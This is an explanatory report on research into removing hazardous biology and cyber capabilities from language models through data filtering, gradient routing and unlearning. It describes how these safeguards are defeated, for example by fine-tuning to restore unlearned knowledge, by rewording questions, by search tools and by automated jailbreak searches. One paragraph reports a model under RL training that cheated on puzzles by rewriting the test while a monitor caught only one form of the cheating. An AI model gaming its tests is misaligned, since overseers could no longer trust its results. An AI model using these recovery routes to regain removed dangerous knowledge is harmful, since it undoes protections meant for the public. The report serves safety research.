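The resulting model was good at answering written questions. It scored above human experts on one set of long-form questions, which the released version had refused to answer. It did far worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training aimed at that skill. In OpenAI's tests, it scored one point higher than o3, then a leading closed model, on one benchmark and lower on the others. In tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly three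 to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model, with browsing.

OpenAI labels models "High" in biology and chemistry if they could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b did not reach that level, or the "High" level in cybersecurity. Other open-weight models already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss-120b on most of the biology tests, so OpenAI considered the added risk small.

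Filtering may have contributed to this result, but nobody can tell how much without an unfiltered version of gpt-oss for comparison. The same problem affects other commercial models. In October 2026, Maiwald and colleagues described filtering as one of the most common safeguards for open-weight language models, citing Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, both older than gpt-oss, but its wide use does not show how much ability it removed.

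### What a search tool can supply

Even if filtering removed everything about a dangerous subject from a model's weights and left its other abilities intact, the model could still find the material online and read it. One participant in the discussion of Wei's post argued that this makes filtering redundant. To stop the model from looking things up, a developer has to either train it not to or monitor its requests and answers. By this reasoning, if either method works, the developer no longer needs the filter.

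Filtering may still help when a model has search tools, because the other safeguards sometimes fail. If the model has to search for a fact, the company can also check the search terms and block the pages that come back. It cannot do this when the model recalls the fact from its weights.

If a model's weights are open, the attacker runs the search tool and the developer cannot block anything. Developers therefore need filtering most for open-weight models, because they lack alternatives, but attackers can also get round it most easily in these models.

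Several results support Wei's concern. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about hazardous biology well when the prompt included the right abstract, though the researchers had found the abstract for them. Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to browse because earlier OpenAI work had shown that browsing substantially raises scores on biological risk tests. Some computational biology tasks should have required analysis, but Anthropic found that its models could do very well on them by searching the literature or recalling known results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on models' internal workings, also names online retrieval as a limit on what any safeguard built into training can guarantee.

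The trial with Opus 4 suggests the same. Both groups had the internet, but the group with the model scored far higher. Part of the difference may have come from facts the model had learned in training that people could not find in two days, and a filter might have removed those. But part of it probably came from the model's ability to find, select and combine information, which a filter for weapons text would leave largely intact.

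However, search does not supply everything. Even with a browser and extra training, the fine-tuned gpt-oss could not match experts at correcting protocols. Such work depends on experience that laboratory staff often never write down. If knowledge is neither in the weights nor online, a search tool cannot provide it, but filtering web text is not the reason the model lacks it.

### Whether a model can work out what it never read

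A sufficiently capable model might not need to look anything up. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people invented the existing dangerous technologies, so a model that understands the underlying science could in principle reinvent them. A milder version of the argument is that models infer more from their training data as they improve, so gaps in the data matter less.

The inventors relied on laboratory experiments as well as reasoning. Much of biology consists of measurements that nobody can deduce from first principles, so a model without experimental results would have to guess them or get somebody to do the experiments. In fields that rely more on reasoning, such as finding flaws in software, a model could test its guesses on a computer, so a missing document would be less of an obstacle.

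In the available experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in the excluded subjects widens as models grow, whereas it should shrink if larger models could infer what was filtered out. Roland and colleagues trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, with more text for the larger ones. They compared models trained on all the data with models trained on general text and virology, but without papers on cybersecurity or nuclear physics or code in Lisp, a little-used programming language. The filtered models kept up with the unfiltered ones in general text and virology at every size, but fell further behind in the excluded subjects as size increased. Brief fine-tuning on those subjects also helped the larger filtered models less than the smaller ones.

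Roland and colleagues suggest that this is because a small model gets better at predicting specialist text mostly by learning general patterns of language, which it can pick up from any text. A large model has already learned those patterns, so more of its further progress depends on specialist knowledge, which a filtered model cannot get.

Rathi and Radford found the same trend in medicine, and Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models. From the smallest protein model to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by 0.071 with it. The filtered models improved 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, though the uncertainty is large (13% to 60%), and 99% as much on other proteins. The filtered models still learned something about viruses from non-viral data.

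Knowledge of one group of viruses also helped little with another. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data of a model with 650 million parameters, its predictions for the remaining families hardly changed. But they also found, as described earlier, that laboratory data on non-viral proteins restored much of a filtered model's lost ability to predict viral mutations.

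These experiments do not directly test frontier models with search tools. Roland and colleagues ran each of their largest models only once and did not check whether the trend continues at commercial scale. They measured how well models predict text, as Rathi and Radford mainly did, and the protein models predict sequences. None of these models had a search tool or spent hours reasoning about a problem, and re-deriving the filtered knowledge would depend on that kind of work. The trend is good evidence that training on more of the permitted text does not by itself fill the gap, but poor evidence about a model that deliberately tries to fill it.

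*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an unanswered question and calls for experiments on when frontier models can learn dangerous abilities from innocuous data, how much data they need and how this changes with scale. O'Brien also wanted a study of how filtering scales, but reported that the two interested research groups, EleutherAI and Geodesic Research, lacked the computing power.

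### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers of biological models have already used filtering in major releases. Evo 2 was trained to predict the next base in a DNA sequence, using about 9 trillion base pairs from all domains of life. Brixi and colleagues, who developed it, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals, plants and fungi. According to *The time window before biological AI spreads*, an article on the governance of such models, this made Evo 2 worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at related prediction tasks.

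Further training narrowed the gap. Black and colleagues (2025), cited by Maiwald and colleagues, found that training Evo 2 on viral genomes of the excluded kind improved some of its dual-use abilities. It is unclear how much of the gap this closed, because there is no version of Evo 2 originally trained with those genomes to compare it with.

ESM3-open, a protein model, was similarly trained without a large set of viral proteins. This filtering substantially weakened its predictions about viral mutations and hardly affected its predictions about other proteins. Unlike Evo 2, Maiwald and colleagues' own models have unfiltered counterparts. As described earlier, further training that took little compute closed almost the whole gap between the filtered and unfiltered versions.

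Some protein models look up related sequences while making a prediction, much as a language model uses a search tool. Maiwald and colleagues warn that filtering may be less effective for these models, and conclude that developers may also have to control access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. They consider controlling the data promising because their own models needed sequences from a particular viral family to model it well. Viral sequences that are already public would be harder to control.

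## Can a capability be confined to parts of the network that are then switched off?

Gradient routing trains a model on the target text but directs what it learns from that text into chosen parts of the network, which the developer can later switch off. Filtering depends on finding nearly all of the target text. In experiments, gradient routing has worked about as well as filtering, and better when many labels were missing. It can also produce models with different abilities for different users from one training run, whereas filtering gives a developer one model with one fixed set of gaps. So far, researchers have tried gradient routing only on models much smaller than commercial ones.

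### How gradient routing works

Each step of training has two halves. In the forward pass, the network reads some text and predicts each next token, which gives a loss. In the backward pass, the training program works out a gradient for every parameter, meaning how much the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. It then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

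new value = old value − step size × gradient

Ordinary training does this for every parameter on every text, so knowledge about viruses can end up anywhere in the network. Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the text:

new value = old value − step size × mask × gradient

Where the mask is 0, the parameter learns nothing from that text, although it can still help to predict it.

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. In their largest test, on a model with 0.7 billion parameters, the team picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "genome" and "vaccine". They routed what the model learned from these tokens to 80 units in each of the first eight layers, then deleted those units. At first the loss rose on all text, slightly more on ordinary web text than on hazardous biology papers. The team then repaired the model with 32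 steps of training on web text and tried to restore its knowledge of virology with two biology documents. The loss ended up 0.18 above its original level on the biology papers and only 0.03 above it on web text. Excluding the 20 tokens from the loss calculation hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those words.

### Selective Gradient Masking

In December 2025, Igor Shilov and colleagues published an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking, in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They reserve a small part of every layer for the target domain. Each layer of a typical language model contains attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a wide block of units that process each position separately. In the main experiment, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in each layer.

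A classifier sorts the training text, and anything it is unsure about stays unlabelled. Each kind of text then follows its own rule:

| Training text | What runs in the forward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as target | The whole network | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as retained | Everything except the reserved part | Everything except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | The whole network | The whole network |

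The rule for target text prevents the rest of the network from learning that text's content. The rule for retained text trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved part, so that its performance does not collapse when that part is removed. At the end of training, the developer sets every parameter in the reserved part to zero.

The original method blocked gradients partway through the backward pass, which distorted the updates of parameters that should have learned normally. It also allowed target text to update some parameters outside the deleted part. Shilov and colleagues compute all the gradients as usual and then discard the unwanted ones. In their Wikipedia experiment, described below, the original method used compute so inefficiently that its final losses roughly matched those of a filtered model a fifth of the way through training.

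### Why missed text does less harm

If the labels were perfect, a developer could just delete the target text. Gradient routing is more useful for text that the labels miss. If a filter misses a virology article, the whole network learns from it. Under gradient routing, an unlabelled virology article can also change the whole network, but most of what the network learns from it still ends up in the reserved part, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

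Their explanation is that the labelled articles make the reserved part good at predicting virology. It then helps to predict unlabelled articles too, so little error remains for the other parameters to learn from. The reserved part may also learn from the unlabelled articles, which would strengthen the effect.

To measure absorption, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the target, and left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With 20% unlabelled, 144 million Spanish tokens could update the whole network. After the switch-off, a model with 64 million parameters predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000 Spanish tokens:

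leakage = 965,000 ÷ 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% even when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more.

Their measurements of individual gradients partly support the explanation. Spanish stories produced much larger updates in the reserved part than English stories did. But the other parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size cannot fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

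The test was also easy, because Spanish and English use mostly different words and the researchers chose the unlabelled stories at random. A real classifier tends to miss virology texts that do not resemble typical ones. The reserved part of the network is trained using the same classifier's labels, so it may be worst at absorbing those texts. Roland and colleagues say such non-random errors still need study.

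### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov and colleagues then tried the method with real labels, which came from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They targeted biology articles, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They labelled a random tenth of the other articles as text to retain and treated the rest as unlabelled.

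For comparison, two models were trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed those on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. Both filtered models trained for as many steps as the others, so they trained on more of the remaining articles.

The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A negative penalty means the model did better than the ordinary one.

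| Method | Biology | Adjacent subjects | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The compute slowdown is 1 ÷ (1 − penalty), so a 95% penalty means a 20-fold slowdown and a 99% penalty means a slowdown of about 100-fold. The researchers give gradient masking's penalty on general subjects as 5% in some places and 6% in others. The penalty rises to about 14% (1 − 0.95 ÷ 1.10) when the baseline is the weak filter instead of the ordinary model, because the compute freed by filtering went to learning more about general subjects.

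Shilov and colleagues consider gradient masking the better compromise because its biology loss was higher than either filter's at any given loss on the adjacent subjects. However, matching the losses means comparing the finished masked model with a weakly filtered one from earlier in its training. A developer choosing between finished models would face a harder decision, because moving from the weak filter to gradient masking raises the penalty on biology from 95% to 99% but also raises that on medicine, chemistry and the environment from 7% to 38%. That may be acceptable for removing weapons knowledge but would be a poor choice for a medical assistant. The pattern was similar when the team targeted military history and warfare instead of biology.

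The knowledge was also hard to restore. The researchers fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens after gradient masking, 92 million after strict filtering, 85 million after weak filtering, and only 13 million after RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal activity on target text. The whole corpus contained about 137 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have needed about two thirds as much biology text as the corpus held to undo gradient masking.

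A generally worse model might relearn more slowly, so the team repeated the comparison using filtered models from earlier in training, when their loss on general subjects matched the masked model's. The masked model then took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered one, but its biology loss fell faster at first, which suggests that gradient masking had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

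### One model with several switches

A developer could in principle keep both versions of such a model, giving the public the one without biology and vetted biologists the complete one. With the settings used on Wikipedia, however, even the complete version was poor at biology. Its penalty on the subject was 85%, probably because the reserved part was too small to learn biology without help from the rest of the network. A larger reserved part and looser masking reduced this penalty to 30%, and switching the part off still raised it to 88%.

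Roland and colleagues, most of whom work at the company AE Studio, designed a method specifically for this purpose and published it in July 2026 with collaborators at Anthropic. They call it gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM. They keep an ordinary network as the core and add a small module to each layer for every target domain. With four domains, the output of the expanded block in each layer is:

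output = core(x) + m₁ × module₁(x) + m₂ × module₂(x) + m₃ × module₃(x) + m₄ × module₄(x)

Here x is the block's input, and each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

During training, the domain of each batch of text determines which modules run. On a batch of virology papers, the core and the virology module run. The virology module always learns from the batch, the core learns from it only part of the time, and the other modules neither run nor learn. On general text, the core always runs and learns. Occasionally, a randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the model learns to handle general text with a module switched on.

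Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simplified account in which only the virology module learns from virology text. In the main experiment, the core also learned from half of the virology batches. This lets some virology into the core, but shutting it out completely weakens the model on other topics. Roland and colleagues tested both extremes on a small model trained on children's stories. They measured the compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an ordinary model needs to reach the same loss. When the core never learned from the target topics, the ratio was 0.69 on switched-off topics, 0.90 on general stories and 0.88 on topics left on. When the core always learned from them, the ratio rose to 0.97 on general stories and 1.04 on topics left on, but it also rose to 0.89 on switched-off topics.

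After training, the company chooses which modules to switch on for each user. A vaccine laboratory could have virology without cybersecurity, and a security firm the reverse. Four modules give 2⁴ = 16 possible combinations. The company can also set a module's m between 0 and 1, which smoothly raises or lowers performance in that module's domain without affecting general text.

For an open-weight release, the developer would delete the dangerous modules before publishing the model. A company that gives vetted users access to the capability has to keep the modules, so anyone who stole the complete model would get them too.

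### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM on a model with 800 million parameters. Its training data consisted of 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. Lisp stood in for specialised code, such as a company's private software. The general data included scientific papers so that the results would reflect differences in subject rather than format.

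The team tested five profiles, one with every module off and four with a single module on. On average, the single GRAM model performed about as well as five separately filtered models on general text and in the domains left on, and about as badly in the domains switched off. Training the filtered models took five times as much compute. Covering all 16 possible profiles by filtering would have taken 16 training runs.

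Other methods can make the same saving. The team also trained a base model on general text, froze it and trained a small add-on for each domain using LoRA, a standard technique. With the same compute as GRAM, this gave similar results. But when the researchers switched on all four domains at once, GRAM's performance on virology stayed the same, while the LoRA add-ons interfered with one another and their performance dropped in every domain.

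GRAM also did better when the team hid half of the labels. In models with 400 million parameters, the compute ratio in the switched-off domains (lower means better removal) was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both LoRA and filtering. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, 0.96 against 0.99. The team suspects that absorption explains the better removal but did not test this directly. It also had to change the sizes of the core and the modules to get good results.

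A ratio of 0.60 is still a small knowledge deficit, equivalent to a slowdown of only 1.7. With all the labels in place, a GRAM model with 200 million parameters had a ratio of 0.69 in the switched-off domains. These figures cannot be compared directly with the slowdown of about 100 on Wikipedia, because the two teams measured compute differently. Each domain also made up only 0.25% of the training text, so even the ordinary model had little specialist knowledge to lose. The experiment is good evidence that GRAM can imitate filtering, but weaker evidence of how much either method would limit a model's knowledge if its training text contained far more virology.

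Recovery after fine-tuning was similar for GRAM and filtering. In the children's stories, a short round of fine-tuning raised the ratio for removed topics from 0.77 to 0.86 with GRAM and from 0.78 to 0.87 with filtering. With MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to make uncertain predictions on target text, the ratio rose from 0.84 to 0.98, almost a full recovery. The 800-million-parameter models showed the same pattern, but the attack on them used only about half a million tokens per domain, repeated many times. Unlike the Wikipedia experiment, this test therefore does not show how much text an attacker would need to restore the ability completely.

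In the scaling experiment described earlier, GRAM closely matched the filtered models at all seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and showed the same widening gap in the excluded domains. Fine-tuning closed less of the gap in larger models partly because the attack used half a million tokens at every size while the training data grew. That was about 22% of the smallest model's training data on each domain and 0.2% of the largest model's.

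The gap is also a relative measure. Roland and colleagues point out that larger models were still better than smaller ones at the removed subjects, so a growing gap does not mean that a very large model would be safe with the module off.

One result at 5 billion parameters is unreliable. With its module on, the largest GRAM model did better on virology than expected from the trend. For that run, Roland and colleagues had improved how they combined gradients but had not reduced the extra virology training that compensated for the old method. They marked their guess at the correct value on the graph with a dotted line.

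### From predicting text to practical ability

Both teams judged their models by how well they predicted text. The models were too small for a test such as WMDP to be informative, so nobody has shown that switching off a module stops a model from completing a dangerous task.

The losses seem to reflect lost knowledge of the subject. In the Wikipedia model, the higher biology loss came from moderate increases on many tokens rather than extreme failures on a few. In example sentences from the GRAM experiment, switching off a module mainly affected predictions of specialist words such as "viral" and "fission", and hardly changed predictions of ordinary words. But a model that struggles to predict these specialist words might still reason well about an experiment if the user supplied them.

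Shilov and colleagues expect their method, like filtering, to be vulnerable to dangerous information in the prompt. In an online discussion of the paper by Roland and colleagues, one participant argued that removal would still help, partly because having the model process millions of tokens of virology would cost an attacker more than querying a model already trained on the subject.

Anthropic has not applied GRAM to any of its commercial models and is not sure it ever will. To use GRAM, a company would have to add the routing to an already complicated training system. It would also have to find out how post-training affects the modules, since Roland and colleagues tested only pretrained models. Teaching the model to follow instructions could strengthen or undo the separation.

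### Choosing the domains in advance

A developer has to decide what each module is for before training starts. If a new danger emerges afterwards, there is no module to switch off for it, and adding one in the same way means training the model again. Having more modules would make such a gap less likely. With the children's stories, Roland and colleagues increased the number of switchable topics from 4 to 20 without harming general performance, though removal became slightly less effective.

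In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each document its own set of removable units instead of working from a short list of domains. They trained a one-billion-parameter model on about 6 million Wikipedia articles. Each layer had 500 shared units and a pool of 8,000 others, and each article used a random 100 from the pool. Knowledge found in only one article tends to collect in that article's units, while knowledge repeated across many articles collects in the shared ones. Switching off an article's units removed facts found only in that article and preserved those also found in others, much like retraining without the article.

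Ghosal and colleagues argue that giving each source entirely separate parameters prevents the model from learning across sources. GRAM partly avoids this problem because its core learns from every domain. The method Ghosal and colleagues propose is better suited to a publisher who wants to remove one article than to a developer who wants to remove virology. The important facts of virology appear in many articles, so they would probably collect in the shared units and remain after the removal. The researchers did remove the Harry Potter books as a group, and the knowledge was hard to relearn, but they had treated the books as a single source from the start.

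### Whether skills separate as subjects do

The experiments sorted text mainly by subject, and a dangerous ability may not follow the same boundaries. GRAM's cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. Switching it off would remove knowledge that both defenders and attackers need. The model's general programming ability would remain in the core, and the model could use it to find flaws in software. Lisp was the closest thing to a skill in the test, but its distinctive notation makes it easy to separate from other code.

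Other research suggests that gradient routing can work on behaviors as well as subjects. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) applied it in post-training to a model that could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by rewriting the test. A monitor detected only one form of cheating, and the team routed what the model learned from the detected attempts to a removable part of the network. Switching that part off almost eliminated all forms of cheating, and the share of puzzles the model solved was still about 16 percentage points higher than before the training.

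Ordinary models also show some separation between skills. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (Nguyen, Bair and Kolter, 2026) cites earlier work in which switching off a few attention heads severely damaged performance on one task but mostly preserved it on unrelated ones. In the paper's own experiments, switching off up to three heads could improve performance on a task, in one case raising a model's arithmetic score from 70.4% to 83.5%.

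Unrelated tasks are easier to separate than attack and defence in software, or weapons work and vaccine research, where the same steps serve both purposes. How much two domains overlap inside a network depends partly on training. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) reports that gradient masking made biology less entangled with other subjects. But when a harmful task and a useful one require the same knowledge, switching off the module that contains it impairs both. Anthropic accepts that some dual-use abilities may be impossible to separate cleanly from general knowledge.

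## Can a capability be removed after the model has learned it?

Current unlearning methods train a finished model further and can lower its score on hazardous questions to near chance in a few hundred steps. However, most of the knowledge stays in the weights, and a modest amount of fine-tuning restores it. Training a new network to imitate the unlearned model gives more lasting results, but in the experiments where this worked as well as filtering the training data, it took 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

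### Why developers want to remove knowledge afterwards

Filtering and gradient routing require a developer to choose the target domain before pretraining, but developers often discover a danger only when they test the finished model. Customers can also add dangerous knowledge later if the developer lets them fine-tune a model on its servers. Li and colleagues point out that the developer could apply unlearning in both cases, just before it makes the model available.

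The alternative to unlearning is to filter the corpus and repeat pretraining. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, call this impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. Unlearning also needs far fewer labels than filtering. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, suppressed an ability almost completely with labelled text amounting to less than 0.01% of the pretraining data.

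Research on unlearning began with privacy, where a person may ask a company to delete their records. The goal there is a model equivalent to one that was never trained on those records. A developer worried about weapons instead wants the model to lose an ability, and usually has only a sample of the text that contributed to it.

Because exact retraining is costly, most methods minimise a sum of two losses instead, as Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*:

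total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse at the target text. The retain loss rises if the model gets worse at the text it should still handle well, and λ sets the balance between the two.

### Gradient ascent, NPO and RMU

Gradient ascent is ordinary training with the sign reversed. It raises the loss on target text while normal training continues on retained text:

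total loss = L(retained text) − λ × L(target text)

Here L is the average of −ln p, as in pretraining, and λ now weights the target text. Because −ln p has no upper limit, the loss on the target text keeps growing as the text's probability approaches zero, so training can always lower the total by damaging the model further. Too much of this training ruins the model's language in general, which researchers call catastrophic collapse.

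*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a method of the same name, NPO, to prevent the collapse. Preference training normally gives a model a better and a worse answer to the same prompt and teaches it to favour the better one. NPO drops the better answer and treats the target text as the worse one. Its loss, as written out in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), is:

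L(NPO) = (2/β) × average of ln(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Here p is the probability that the current model gives the target text, p₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. This loss cannot fall below zero, so training has a natural end. If r is p/p₀, NPO's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). This factor is 1 at the start, when r is 1. With β at 0.9, a common setting, it falls to about 0.03 by the time the probability has dropped to a hundredth of its original value. If β is close to zero, the factor stays near 1 and NPO behaves like gradient ascent.

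Li and colleagues' method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), acts on the model's internal activity instead of its predictions. At any given layer, the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, or vector. Call this vector h. RMU picks a random direction u, keeps it fixed, and minimises:

total loss = average of ‖h(new) − c·u‖² on target text + α × average of ‖h(new) − h(old)‖² on retained text

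The first term drives the activity for every hazardous token towards the same large, meaningless vector, whose size depends on the constant c. Later layers have trouble processing this activity. The second term keeps the activity on other text as it was before. Li and colleagues needed to change the weights of only three layers, in at most 500 updates, so the method takes very little compute.

RMU's developers used general Wikipedia articles as the retained text. They had collected harmless biology and computing texts for this purpose, but found that RMU worked better when the retained text was clearly different from the target, because similar text could teach the model the same knowledge again. As a result, the training did not specifically protect the subjects closest to the target.

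### The first results on weapons knowledge

The table gives Li and colleagues' 2024 scores before and after RMU. Guessing scores 25%.

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security | MMLU college biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 52.4% → 25.9% | 65.0% → 45.0% | 68.1% → 63.2% |
| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 57.2% → 22.3% | 84.0% → 46.0% | 88.9% → 84.0% |
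| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 50.0% → 34.3% | 80.0% → 58.0% | 82.6% → 81.3% |

RMU lowered the average over all MMLU subjects by only one or two points. Older methods did much worse. The best of the three tested on Zephyr-7B left the biology score at 43.8% and cut the model's conversation rating from 7.33 to 1.43, whereas RMU lowered the rating only to 7.10.

RMU was less precise on subjects close to the target. Two of the three models fell to about the level of guessing in virology, a subject that doctors need, and all three lost about 20 points or more in computer security. Scores in general biology fell much less.

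Li and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained to read the right answer from the model's internal activity did only slightly better than chance. An automated search for jailbreaks defeated the original Yi-34B within 50 steps but produced only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. The team tried this on just one question from each field, however. Fine-tuning an unlearned model on the cybersecurity texts did restore its cybersecurity score, and the team concluded that RMU does not protect models with open weights.

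### How much of the knowledge comes back

When a model's score recovers after fine-tuning, the knowledge may have survived unlearning, or the fine-tuning may have taught it again. To tell which, Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn a set of facts that are nearly independent of one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events. They then retrained it on 628 questions about these facts and tested it on the remaining 157. Learning the year of one event does not help a model guess the year of another, so any improvement on the test questions had to come from knowledge that was still in the weights.

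Their measure was:

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining ÷ accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

They tested gradient ascent balanced by ordinary training, RMU, and training on wrong answers, mainly with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. For facts learned in pretraining, including a set of WMDP questions, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88%. This rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because it counts lucky guesses. If the original model scored 65%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 57% after the attack, which is still about four fifths of the original lead over guessing.

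Deeb and Roger applied RMU so strongly that accuracy on retained questions dropped to 25%, yet retraining still restored much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. This suggests that the methods didn't fail just because they had to spare the model's other abilities.

The results differed for random birthdays, which the researchers had invented and taught to the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35% after gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, but still high after RMU. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge superficially, which makes that knowledge easier to remove. Many tests of unlearning first teach a model made-up facts, so they may overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

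The researchers checked their procedure on a model that certainly had hidden knowledge. They trained only the first half of its layers on birthdays, reaching 98% accuracy, and then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden knowledge, but it can miss some of it, so a low recovery rate would not guarantee that the knowledge had been removed.

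*Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, an online analysis of RMU's internal effects, gives a likely reason for the high recovery. On hazardous topics, RMU mostly floods the network's internal activity with "junk", which makes the answers incoherent. Removing this junk with a simple correction restored most of the coherence and a significant part of the knowledge. Some knowledge remained out of reach, so RMU also has a smaller, deeper effect.

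Rewording a question can be enough to recover knowledge that a model was trained to forget. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, made models unlearn facts about fictional authors. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, produced nonsense when asked what a named author's father did for a living, but answered correctly when the question described the author without giving the name. Across such indirect questions, RMU reduced leaks by only 6.7% compared with the original model.

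Newer experiments have had similar results. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) reports that after a standard form of gradient ascent, a model regained half of the lost ability within 30 steps of fine-tuning. In the Wikipedia experiment described earlier, biology knowledge returned about seven times as fast after RMU as after gradient masking.

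### Training a new network on the unlearned model's answers

Lee and colleagues found the same quick recovery in a model that behaved almost exactly like one that had never learned the subject. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second one on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster, which shows that its weights still held knowledge of Korean.

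The team also trained a third network, starting from random weights, to reproduce the oracle's predictions, a method called distillation. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. In distillation, the new model (the student) learns only from the predictions of the existing model (the teacher), so it does not acquire knowledge that never affects them.

In practice a developer has no oracle, because making one requires training a new model on filtered data. Lee and colleagues therefore used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They removed Korean from one set of models, and multiplication and division from another set that was meant to keep addition and subtraction. Distilling these models into students slowed relearning considerably for all three unlearning methods they tried. In some cases the student was nearly as slow to relearn as a model trained on filtered data.

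The student's resistance to relearning depended on its teacher. In arithmetic, a teacher treated with RMU correctly answered 62% of the addition and subtraction questions and 6.8% of the others. A teacher treated with MaxEnt, which makes predictions on target text uncertain, scored 80% and 1.3%. The RMU teacher's student was clearly less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt teacher's.

Distilling into a random network means training a whole model again. To save some of the work, the team only partly damaged the unlearned model and then repaired it by distillation:

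damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

Setting α to 0 leaves the network unchanged, while setting both α and β to 1 makes it start from scratch. In the language experiment, both the resistance to relearning and the amount of computing needed grew roughly in line with α. At the strongest setting, the model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% as much computing. Compared with filtering, distillation reduces the need for labels more than the need for computing, because it can use unlabelled text.

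The method has done less well on weapons knowledge. Lee and colleagues applied a milder version, with α at 0.25, to the public model Gemma-2-2B. It slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores fell by 4.88% on average, and rival methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. The team suspects the cause was too little repair, since it distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus. A large company could use far more text, but nobody has yet shown that the strong results with small models carry over to a model with extensive weapons knowledge.

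Companies already distil large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. If a company makes the large model unlearn the dangerous material before distilling it, the small model gets the extra protection for little additional money. The large model, which is usually the most capable, does not get this protection.

### Pushing the weights away from their starting point

Another remedy rests on the idea that relearning is quick because unlearning leaves the weights close to where they were. Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues proposed a method in *From Dormant to Deleted* (2025) that trains on retained text while moving the weights as far as possible from their original values. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* gives its objective as:

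total loss = L(retained text) − λ × √(average of (new weight − old weight)²)

The formula does not use the target text. The model loses whatever the training on retained text does not preserve, which may include harmless knowledge that the developer forgot to put in the retained set.

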